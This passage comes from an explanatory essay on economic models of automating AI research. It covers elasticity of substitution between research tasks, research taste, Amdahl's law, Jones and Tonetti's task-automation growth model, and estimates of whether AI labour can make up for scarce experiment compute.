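where throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute. An AI with five times the taste gets five times as much out of every experiment. Better coding helps less, because the laboratory runs short of computing power. Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the model. Within coding, the model treats tasks as strong complements, with σ at about a third.

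The resulting hybrid is close to a weakest-link model for coding and an average-skill model for taste. AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the laboratory's taste is the average across the remaining humans and the AIs. Averaging seems to undervalue the people who set a laboratory's direction. If three researchers out of 1,000 have 3.7 times the taste of everyone else, they raise the average by less than 1%.

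Other forecasters, including Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, convert improvements in AI into a number of extra workers running in parallel. AI Futures Project considers taste a much more natural unit, though it is harder to measure. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that there was essentially no public research on how quickly AI's research taste improves, although evaluations had begun to appear by mid-2026.

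### Why one number might be enough

Perhaps the best argument for using a single number is that skills tend to improve together. If all seven research tasks went ten times as fast, research would go ten times as fast at any value of σ, because the smallest speedup would equal the average speedup. The weakest-link and average-skill models therefore give different results only when AI's abilities are uneven.

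Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that a great engineer and a great scientist may differ more in what they know than in how they plan or notice that they are stuck. This is one reason for the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder could already do all of AI research. Lifland has also argued that months-long coding projects are nearly as vague as research and offer few intermediate results that a computer can check. An AI that learns to do them may therefore have most of what it needs for research. But Kokotajlo and Lifland also observe that AI helps more with running experiments than with choosing them.

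Research taste may also carry over from one domain to another. If it does, improving it helps with many parts of research at once, and the number of different activities in a laboratory matters less. But taste probably comes from seeing the results of many experiments, so the taste of an AI trained on old research records may go out of date as the field moves on.

Laboratories can also gain speed by reorganising their work around what AI does well, and a fixed list of tasks leaves out these gains. Today, a team that got all of a company's chips instead of a fifth would work perhaps 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If AI wrote the code almost instantly, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the same increase in chips to make the team about five times as fast, so the company could put all its chips on its most urgent project. It could also choose smaller experiments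 and stop unpromising ones early.

Finally, much progress in AI is incremental, and small improvements don't all depend on one another. Seventy separate 1% improvements double a model's efficiency, and a laboratory that finds only sixty of them still gets a gain of 82%. Adding up contributions makes sense for this kind of work, but much less sense if progress depends on a few ideas that most researchers would never have.

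### A thousand students and one Alec Radford

Tadepalli's objection about first-year students follows from efficiency units. If a student contributes a thousandth as much as Alec Radford, then 1,000 students equal one Radford, and 2,000 are better. Setting λ below one doesn't change this, because it lowers the return to total effort no matter who supplies it. In the model, enough copies of a weak AI can likewise replace a strong one.

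This objection is more serious for some kinds of work than others. Many mediocre attempts can replace skill when success is easy to recognise, as with making a program run faster, but not when none of the students would think of the right experiment or nobody could pick it out from thousands of bad proposals. The later AI Futures model partly avoids the objection, since extra copies of an AI with poor taste don't improve the laboratory's taste. But in that model, doubling the number of experiments still fully makes up for halving the taste.

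Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that quantity can't always replace quality, but they use the point to argue that progress will be faster. They say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never play as well as the best chess programs. If new algorithms bring abilities that no amount of older AI could supply, forecasts based only on efficiency gains will be too low.

### A bet against Amdahl's law

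Kokotajlo and Lifland respond to the objection that, under Amdahl's law, any task AI can't speed up limits the speed of research as a whole. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to limit the speed-up to a factor of two. But the law assumes a fixed amount of work, and choosing better experiments reduces the work needed. If each of the AI's experiments is worth ten ordinary ones, research progresses at least ten times as fast.

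The reply is correct as long as research taste has a great deal of room for improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best humans, mainly because they see no sign of a ceiling among humans.

One critic, who called AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law, argued that the reply treats research as two factors multiplied together when it consists of many different activities. Laboratories also collect data, design tests and manage training runs, and good experiments don't make up for failures in all of these. A speed-up of 2,000, for example, is possible only if less than 0.05% of the necessary work stays at human speed. The critic also expected skill at choosing experiments to develop late, so it couldn't compensate for other weaknesses early on.

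Defenders of the forecast answered that its milestones rule this out. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job, including the tasks hardest for AI, so no research task stays at human speed. The critic accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But a milestone that includes the hardest tasks is also harder to reach. The critic therefore questioned whether the four years of human work that the forecast allows would be enough to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and whether such a researcher could make enough progress with a fixed supply of chips.

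## What happens when tasks are automated one after another?

A family of economic models combines the two approaches. Human and AI work add up within any task AI can do, but the tasks are complements. AI takes over more tasks as it improves, so these models also need an assumption about how fast that happens.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) set out the standard version in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They wrote about the whole economy, where machines have been taking over people's tasks for at least 200 years, and treated AI as the latest stage of that process. Tadepalli's model of AI research has almost the same structure, with computing power in place of machines.

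### When AI labour adds up

Suppose AI can do a fraction α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. The laboratory has L human researchers. It also has effective compute X, the research labour that its chips supply when they run AI workers, counted in human equivalents. If it spreads AI labour evenly over the automated tasks and its people evenly over the others, research effort is

R = [ α·(X/α)^ρ + (1 − α)·(L/(1 − α))^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ is again (σ − 1)/σ

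This holds only if there is enough AI labour for each automated task to get at least as much work as each human one. If there is less, people do better to help with the automated tasks until every task gets the same amount of work, and research effort is then L + X. The switch happens when α equals X/(L + X).

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 2,000. If AI can do at least two-thirds of the tasks, research effort triples, whatever σ is. If AI can do only half of them, effort rises about 2.7-fold at σ = 0.5. If AI can do 90%, effort still only triples, because the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

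Within this family of models, the average-skill model is therefore correct as long as AI labour is scarce compared with the range of tasks it can do. When AI can do 90% of tasks, σ makes no difference until AI labour reaches nine times human labour, and by then research effort has grown tenfold.

### The ceiling on research effort

Now let AI labour grow without limit. Since ρ is negative when σ is below one, the first term in the formula shrinks to zero and leaves only the human tasks:

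R = [ (1 − α)·(L/(1 − α))^ρ ]^(1/ρ) = L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Research effort can't exceed this amount, however many AI workers the laboratory runs.

The ceiling is the product of two gains. The first comes from moving people off the automated tasks. If α is 0.9, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, which multiplies research effort by 1/(1 − α), or 10. The second comes from the abundance of automated work, which makes up for part of the shortage of human work and multiplies effort by a further (1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). With α still at 0.9, this second factor is 1 at σ = 0, 10 at σ = 0.5, and about 37 at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. The ceiling is therefore 10, 100, and about 370 times the human level at these three values of σ. The first two ceilings are the same as in the ten-task project.

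The table shows how research effort approaches the ceiling when AI can do 90% of tasks. Each figure is a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| σ between tasks | AI labour 4 times human labour | 9 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 5 | 10 | 68 | 207 | 370 |

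Tasks are complements in every row, so we can infer very little from that alone about how fast research could go. Duplicated effort narrows the range but doesn't eliminate it. If λ is 0.5 in the law of motion for ideas, progress is about 3 times as fast at the lowest ceiling and about 19 times as fast at the highest.

When σ is high, the ceiling may also be too far away to matter for a long time. At σ = 0.61, a laboratory with 100 AI researchers for every human reaches less than a fifth of the ceiling. At σ = 0.3, the same laboratory would gain almost nothing from more AI researchers.

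The ceiling depends heavily on the last few tasks. Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by as much as the first 90% did, so at σ = 0.5 it rises from 100 to 10,000 times the human level. If AI can do every task, there is no ceiling. The formula assumes that people can move freely between tasks. If they can't move at all, the gain from moving them to the remaining tasks disappears, and with 90% automation the ceilings at σ = 0, 0.5 and 0.61 fall to 1, 10 and 37 times the human level.

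### Why spending drifts to the slow tasks

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow-growing productivity, including many services, expand. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As food gets cheaper, people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so they spend less on food and more on things that have not become cheaper. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

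A laboratory can likewise spend heavily on human researchers while AI does nearly all of the work. Suppose again that AI can do 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5, and that the laboratory pays for each kind of labour according to what a little more of it would add to output. People receive 10% of total spending on labour when AI labour is nine times human labour, 55% when it is 100 times, and 93% when it is 1,000 times.

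Automation has the opposite effect, because each newly automated task moves spending from people to machines. Aghion and colleagues show that the two effects can balance. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the economy can grow steadily, with a stable division of income between people and machines, even as automation approaches 100%. This could explain why growth didn't speed up over a long history of automation.

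The ceiling rises by about x/(1 − σ) a year, where x is that constant fraction, the automation rate. If firms automate 2% of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.5, the ceiling rises by about 4% a year. Doubling x increases this rate as much as raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75, so a forecaster who is confident about σ but not about x can still be badly wrong.

### Seventy years of automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure the automation rate using US data from 1950 to 2023. They want to explain growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth that doesn't come from adding workers or machines. In US private business, total factor productivity rose by 1.2% a year.

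One of their results is that the act of automating a task contributes nothing to this growth. A firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves no money at first. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps improving quickly and the person would have improved slowly. Productivity growth is therefore

baseline growth + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead)

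where baseline growth is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus any other sources of productivity, and machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For private business, the figures are roughly −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, which gives the 1.2%.

Separating the two parts requires the automation rate, which official statistics don't record. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On those figures, firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. The rate was 3.2% in software and 4.2% in the computer industry.

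They also assume that the tasks automated next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. People are slow at tasks they find hard, so automating one frees many workers for the rest. With σ at 0.3, the resulting concentration of workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. That is slightly more than the total 2.3% growth in labour's productivity, which is why the baseline is negative. If newly automated tasks had needed less labour than average, the baseline could have been higher.

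Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, because the tasks still done by humans would have limited the gains from better machines.

This result depends heavily on the language model's estimates. If the true automation rate was half the estimate, the minimum gap by which machines improved faster than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, so the data no longer show that machines improved much faster. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times.

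### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, they add a feedback loop in which output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks. They set σ at 0.3, the low end of the 0.3 to 0.7 range mostly found in studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Those studies include the effect of firms switching tasks to machines, so σ between a fixed set of tasks should be lower. They also point out that computers' share of US income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If tasks were substitutes, the share should have risen.

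In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If AI can eventually do everything, income becomes infinite before 2060, which in practice means growth has become too fast for the model to describe.

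Jones and Tonetti also compare three long-run outcomes, in which machines take over every task, all but a share that shrinks towards zero, or all but 3%. In the last case, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their tasks. But under the historical pattern, the three paths look the same for 75 years, so a forecaster could not tell from growth figures which one the economy was on.

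Whether growth explodes in the middle case depends on a ratio that they approximate as

(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

The 3% is the economy's total growth rate at the start, and x/(1 − σ) is the rate at which the ceiling rises. Growth explodes if the ratio is above one. The ratio is about 1 at private business's automation rate and about 2 at the computer industry's. These historical rates put the economy near the borderline, where small changes in σ or x determine whether growth eventually explodes. Even with a ratio of 2, the explosion takes about 40 years, because people still have to do the tasks that haven't been automated yet.

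The results changed between versions. In January 2026 slides, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and got a ratio of 1.4, which meant infinite income in about 178 years. The March paper's ratio for private business is 0.95, which means no explosion in the middle case. But the forecast for the next few decades barely changed, with income in 2060 at 19% above trend in the January version and 13% above in March. Changing σ affects this forecast less than one might expect because the model still has to fit the same past growth.

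Drawing a broader conclusion from this work in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects large gains only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Balsinde (2026) reports a delay of 75 years before explosive growth in a summary of a February talk on *Past Automation and Future AI*. That figure is based on an earlier version of the paper and on the historical pace of automation, so it isn't a general property of weak links.

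### What infinite software would add

A popular illustration of weak links imagines software that is infinitely productive. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and Jones told an audience in May 2026 that having an infinite amount of it would make the country just 2% richer. The slides don't give the σ behind this figure. The formula in Jones and Tonetti's paper is

output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

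where s is the share of spending on the tasks that become infinitely productive. For a small s, the gain equals s only when σ is 0.5. At σ = 0.3, which the paper uses everywhere else, infinite software adds about 0.9%. At σ = 0.75 it adds about 6%, and at σ = 1 the gain is infinite.

The choice of σ matters more when AI automates a larger share of the economy. Suppose AI does all cognitive work, which accounts for a third of output, with infinite productivity. Output rises by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, and it more than triples at σ = 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a similar calculation in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by only 19%. The formula gives this result at σ = 0.2.

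These calculations hold constant the amount of work on all other tasks, so they include the gain from abundant automated work but leave out the gain from people moving to the remaining tasks. If everyone whose cognitive work AI took over found equally productive work elsewhere, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be almost 80% instead of just under 20%. Jones and Tonetti present the examples as a warm-up, and their simulations let workers move. But people often quote the 2% figure alone, as if it were the full effect of automating software.

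### From the economy to the laboratory

Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy, and their model's structure applies to AI research better than its numbers do. The 2% is small largely because software is a small part of the economy, but coding is a much larger part of AI research. If coding were half of a laboratory's work, making it infinitely fast would double research effort at σ = 0.5 if the programmers then did nothing, and quadruple it if they moved to other tasks.

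Many of the tasks that seem likely to hold back the economy are irrelevant to AI research. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. AI researchers don't need any of these to test a new training method. An AI company could therefore automate nearly all of its research while most of the economy still depended on human labour.

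Other differences could make research slower. In the economy, higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again. Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed, arguing that an intelligence explosion would be too fast for chip supply to respond. Extra AI labour then has to come from more efficient software, so automating more tasks isn't enough. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could be a bottleneck even if AI did every research task. The value σ = 0.3 comes from studies of capital and labour across industries, so it is weak evidence about σ in AI research. Economists have separate estimates for AI research.

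The assumption about which tasks are automated next fits the start of research automation fairly well, since coding takes a lot of human time and AI took it over early, but it may fit the end badly. Choosing problems and deciding what to scale up take relatively few hours, so α, which weights tasks by time, could be close to one while people still make the most important decisions. The formula would then give a very high ceiling. But programmers can't easily take over these decisions, so the lower ceiling, which assumes people don't move between tasks, is probably more accurate.

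Automation may also create new tasks. Jones and Tonetti keep their list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers till the soil with a tractor instead of an ox. They note that when tasks are complements, adding a new essential task could easily reduce output. In research, checking AI's work is an obvious candidate for such a task. If it becomes essential and only people can do it, part of the gain from automating other tasks will disappear.

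### Does the past set the pace?

Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on economic history, whereas AI forecasters have mostly based it on the progress of AI itself. In Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, the share of tasks AI can do depends on the computing power and algorithms behind the largest training runs. Davidson gave a median of about three years for takeoff, which he defined as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

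Epoch AI's *GATE* also links progress in computing power and algorithms to automation, and then to the rest of the economy. An online version lets users change the settings. By default, workers who lose tasks to AI move to the remaining ones without friction, but users can rule this out. In models of this kind, letting workers move raises the ceiling tenfold when 90% of tasks are automated and AI labour is unlimited.

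Both models treat tasks as complements, as Jones and Tonetti do. The gap between Davidson's three years and their several decades therefore mostly reflects a disagreement about how quickly AI automates successive tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because Davidson's figure covers what AI could do, while theirs covers what firms have actually automated.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model has nothing specific to AI. The model is based on more than 40 years of data, but what AI developers have learned in the past three to five years may call for different parameters. In the model, ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task is holding them back. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI research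 can't advance faster than the rest of the economy. Because growth in the model is limited mainly by slow-growing human labour, Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment.

The point about aiming research at bottlenecks seems especially relevant to AI companies, which can see where their research is slow and train their models to help with it. But they can do this only for tasks they know how to train for. A company can reward a model for writing code that passes tests much more easily than for choosing a research direction that proves useful two years later. Coey also concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

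Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the pace more directly. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The blog's author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of the model, and thinks robots will match typical human workers by about 2030. Much of the evidence for this is METR's time-horizon trend, which the author extends to physical work. That extension is a big step because METR's tasks are all done on a computer. The argument is stronger for AI research, which is also done mostly on computers.

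According to Bayesian Investor, the slow growth in Jones's model comes almost entirely from a low σ, which a later version sets at 0.2, and hardly at all from the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti's March scenarios suggest otherwise. Both use σ = 0.3 and differ mainly in how fast machines improve, yet one gives growth of 2.5% in 2075 and the other can give infinite income before 2060. Bayesian Investor is right, though, that σ between human and automated tasks stops mattering once AI can do every essential task.

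Jones and Tonetti's closest reply is their computer-industry scenario, which drops the assumption that AI will spread at the usual historical pace. The explosion still takes decades. But this scenario's pace also comes from the past. At 4.2% a year, firms need about 16 years to automate half of their remaining tasks. If a laboratory started with no automation and automated a quarter of its tasks in two years, its rate would be about 14% a year, more than three times as fast. AI companies' reports about coding make such a rate believable.

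A high rate at the start may not last, however. The model assumes that AI will keep automating the same fraction of the remaining tasks, but those tasks may get harder. Jones's essay points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Neither fast progress on coding nor 70 years of data on farms, shops and factories is a good guide to how soon AI will take over those decisions.

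## Can more AI labour make up for scarce computing power?

An AI that could do every thinking task in research would still need chips to test its ideas. Computing power for experiments may therefore remain a weakest link even after full automation removes the limits set by human labour.

Modellers differ widely on whether more AI labour can make up for scarce computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes experiment compute the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to simplify the calculations, so a million extra AI researchers would not speed up that progress. Tadepalli, whose model leaves experiments out, accepts that they could be a strong complement to labour. The disagreement is again about σ, this time between research labour and experiment compute.

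Experiments already take up most of the computing power used for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training runs behind its products. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the openly documented OLMo 3 models are similar.

### Why small experiments are not enough

Researchers save compute by trying ideas on small models first, but some ideas work much better or much worse as models grow. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson treats this as a crux of the debate about runaway software progress.

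Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a study that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In training runs of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the transformer matched the LSTM's performance with about a sixth of the compute. In runs 30 times larger, it needed one twenty-sixth. A laboratory that ran only the smaller test would have greatly underestimated how much compute the transformer saves at larger scale.

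Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good in small models but not in large ones. Other ideas are useless until models reach a certain size. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time.

How much a laboratory can learn therefore depends on how large its experiments must be. OpenAI's 2024 compute for experiments was enough for nine runs, each as large as all its final training runs combined. If experiments a thousandth of that size were just as informative, OpenAI could have run 9,000 of them instead.

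### Inferring σ from what laboratories buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024).

The method assumes that companies get their research done as cheaply as possible. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company should buy more compute per employee, and the size of its response shows how easily one replaces the other:

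ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with σ = 1 buys ten times as much per employee and splits its spending as before. With σ = 0.5, it buys only about three times as much per employee, and a larger share of its budget goes to staff. The constant differs between companies to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

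Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They measured the price of compute as the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for chip speed.

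In this baseline version, σ is 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes and plenty of AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

The other version counts frontier experiments instead of raw compute. A frontier experiment is one as large as the company's main training runs, so the number a company can afford is its research compute divided by its training compute. This adds a term to the equation:

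ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra frontier experiments.

An invented example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company ends up with 100 times as much research compute per employee. A tenfold change in price has produced a hundredfold change in quantity, so σ is 2. But suppose the company's training runs have also become 100 times larger. A frontier experiment now costs ten times more relative to wages, and the company runs as many per employee as before. It hasn't responded to the higher price, so σ is 0. In both readings the company spends a growing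 share of its budget on compute. In the first it does so because compute is cheaper, and in the second because it can't do without increasingly expensive experiments.

### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
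| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. This is true of the frontier version but not quite of the baseline, where calculating compute prices differently brings σ below one, making compute and labour weak complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out σ = 1.

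The weakest measurement is research compute. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one, which is 27 times higher. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the years would. Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate in particular could be badly wrong, because using a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

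The fixed ratio also makes the frontier version look better than it is. That version explains 98% of the variation in the data, but research compute is always a third of training compute, so the same figures appear on both sides of the equation.

Whitfill and Wu don't say in the paper which version is right. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ. They add that four companies over a few years are a small sample, that causation may run in both directions, and that the model treats all researchers as equally good. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

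They suggest that companies could settle the matter by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A doubling is probably too small to be informative. If labour and compute have equal weight in the constant-elasticity formula, doubling the researchers speeds up research by 33% at σ = 0.5, 41% at σ = 1 and 46% at σ = 2, and few managers could tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, research would be 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times as fast, respectively.

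### Why the answer matters so much

Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers, so that better software supplies more research labour, while the stock of chips stays fixed. In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find:

| σ between labour and compute | Progress keeps accelerating if |
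|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (labour's weight) is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is less than zero |

The last condition would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The condition at σ = 1 is demanding too. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use r (λ/β in the law of motion) for the returns to software research, meaning the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If compute were not a constraint, software progress would be self-reinforcing whenever r was above 1. But they estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending, so at σ = 1 labour has a weight of only one-third, and r must be above 3.

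Growth at OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT suggests that r is too low. Ho and Whitfill's figures for the company's staff and compute, combined with a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, give an r of about 0.95. Epoch AI more recently guessed that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2, but that is still too low.

### Making experiments go further

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the bottleneck is weaker than this. It begins with the limits that economists' estimates of σ would imply. If labour and compute have equal weight, unlimited AI labour makes research at most twice as fast at σ = 0.5, about six times as fast at σ = 0.71 (a value close to an estimate for US manufacturing), and 32 times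 as fast at σ = 0.83.

Forethought considers any limit below ten implausible, after asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour. AI laboratories can often test their products at a thousandth of full size, unlike a washing-machine factory. They can also choose experiments more carefully, optimise the code so that each one uses less compute, and stop unpromising runs early.

Some of these savings are more limited than others. If bugs and hopeless runs waste half of a laboratory's experiment compute, eliminating them can at most double the number of useful experiments. Choosing experiments better and learning from smaller ones have no such obvious limit. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed skill at learning from small experiments changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. If AI kept getting better at it, however, the effect would be the same as a growing supply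 of frontier experiments.

Forethought points out that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles at any value of σ, and the requirement for an explosion falls back to r above 1.

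The reply is that laboratories use efficiency gains to train more capable models with all the chips they have, instead of continuing to test models of the same ability. A frontier experiment therefore takes as large a share of those chips as before. A company could avoid this by freezing the ability of its test models for a while, but it would then learn nothing about ideas that work only in more capable models.

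Forethought argues from history that a lack of near-frontier experiments is not a serious bottleneck for software progress. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell considerably, yet software progress didn't slow down.

This argument works only if the progress came from new discoveries, and Epoch AI suggests that much of it may not have. In the study that compared transformers and LSTMs, most of the efficiency gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, two changes that help more in larger training runs. As companies trained larger models, the gains from these changes grew, which looks like steady software progress even if researchers are discovering little. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would stop. The study measured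 runs of up to 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Better training data may offer a way around scarce compute. Epoch AI thinks that improvements in data explain much of recent software progress, and points out that capabilities rose over a recent year without much growth in training compute. AI workers could write practice problems and build training environments without running many large experiments. Forethought argues, about weakest-link models in general, that a laboratory needs only one good route to better AI and will take whichever depends least on compute.

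Forethought also argues that estimates of σ from other industries measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI workers would also become smarter and faster. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied perhaps twofold, but forecasters apply them to increases of many thousandfold. σ also tends to be higher over long periods, because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in days or weeks, though they would still have to wait for experiments to find out whether the new methods work.

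Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that within this range compute will hardly matter until late in an intelligence explosion. But the formula suggests that compute could matter sooner if σ is near the low end of the range. When research labour has grown 1,000-fold, research is 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83. When labour has grown 100,000-fold, research is 316 times as fast at σ = 1 and 20 times as fast at σ = 0.83.

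The two organisations differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year. Epoch AI's essay leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, but still puts the chance of a similar outcome at about 15%.

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and lets higher economic output pay for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Scarce compute could therefore prevent an explosion from software alone but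 only delay a broader one.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand times as fast

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips can't divide its research into parallel tasks indefinitely. The usual models account for this only through λ, an exponent applied to the number of researchers. At λ = 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast, and a million times as many make progress 1,000 times as fast. Speed has no upper limit in these models, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not do this, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

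This matters more for AI than it did for people. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than total human cognitive labour. Forecasters are therefore applying λ to workforces far larger than any they could have used to estimate it.

Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, adds "parallelization technology" to the model in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. This is whatever helps researchers split up a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In this weakest-link model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for using them all at once, so organisation can limit research even when inputs are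 plentiful.

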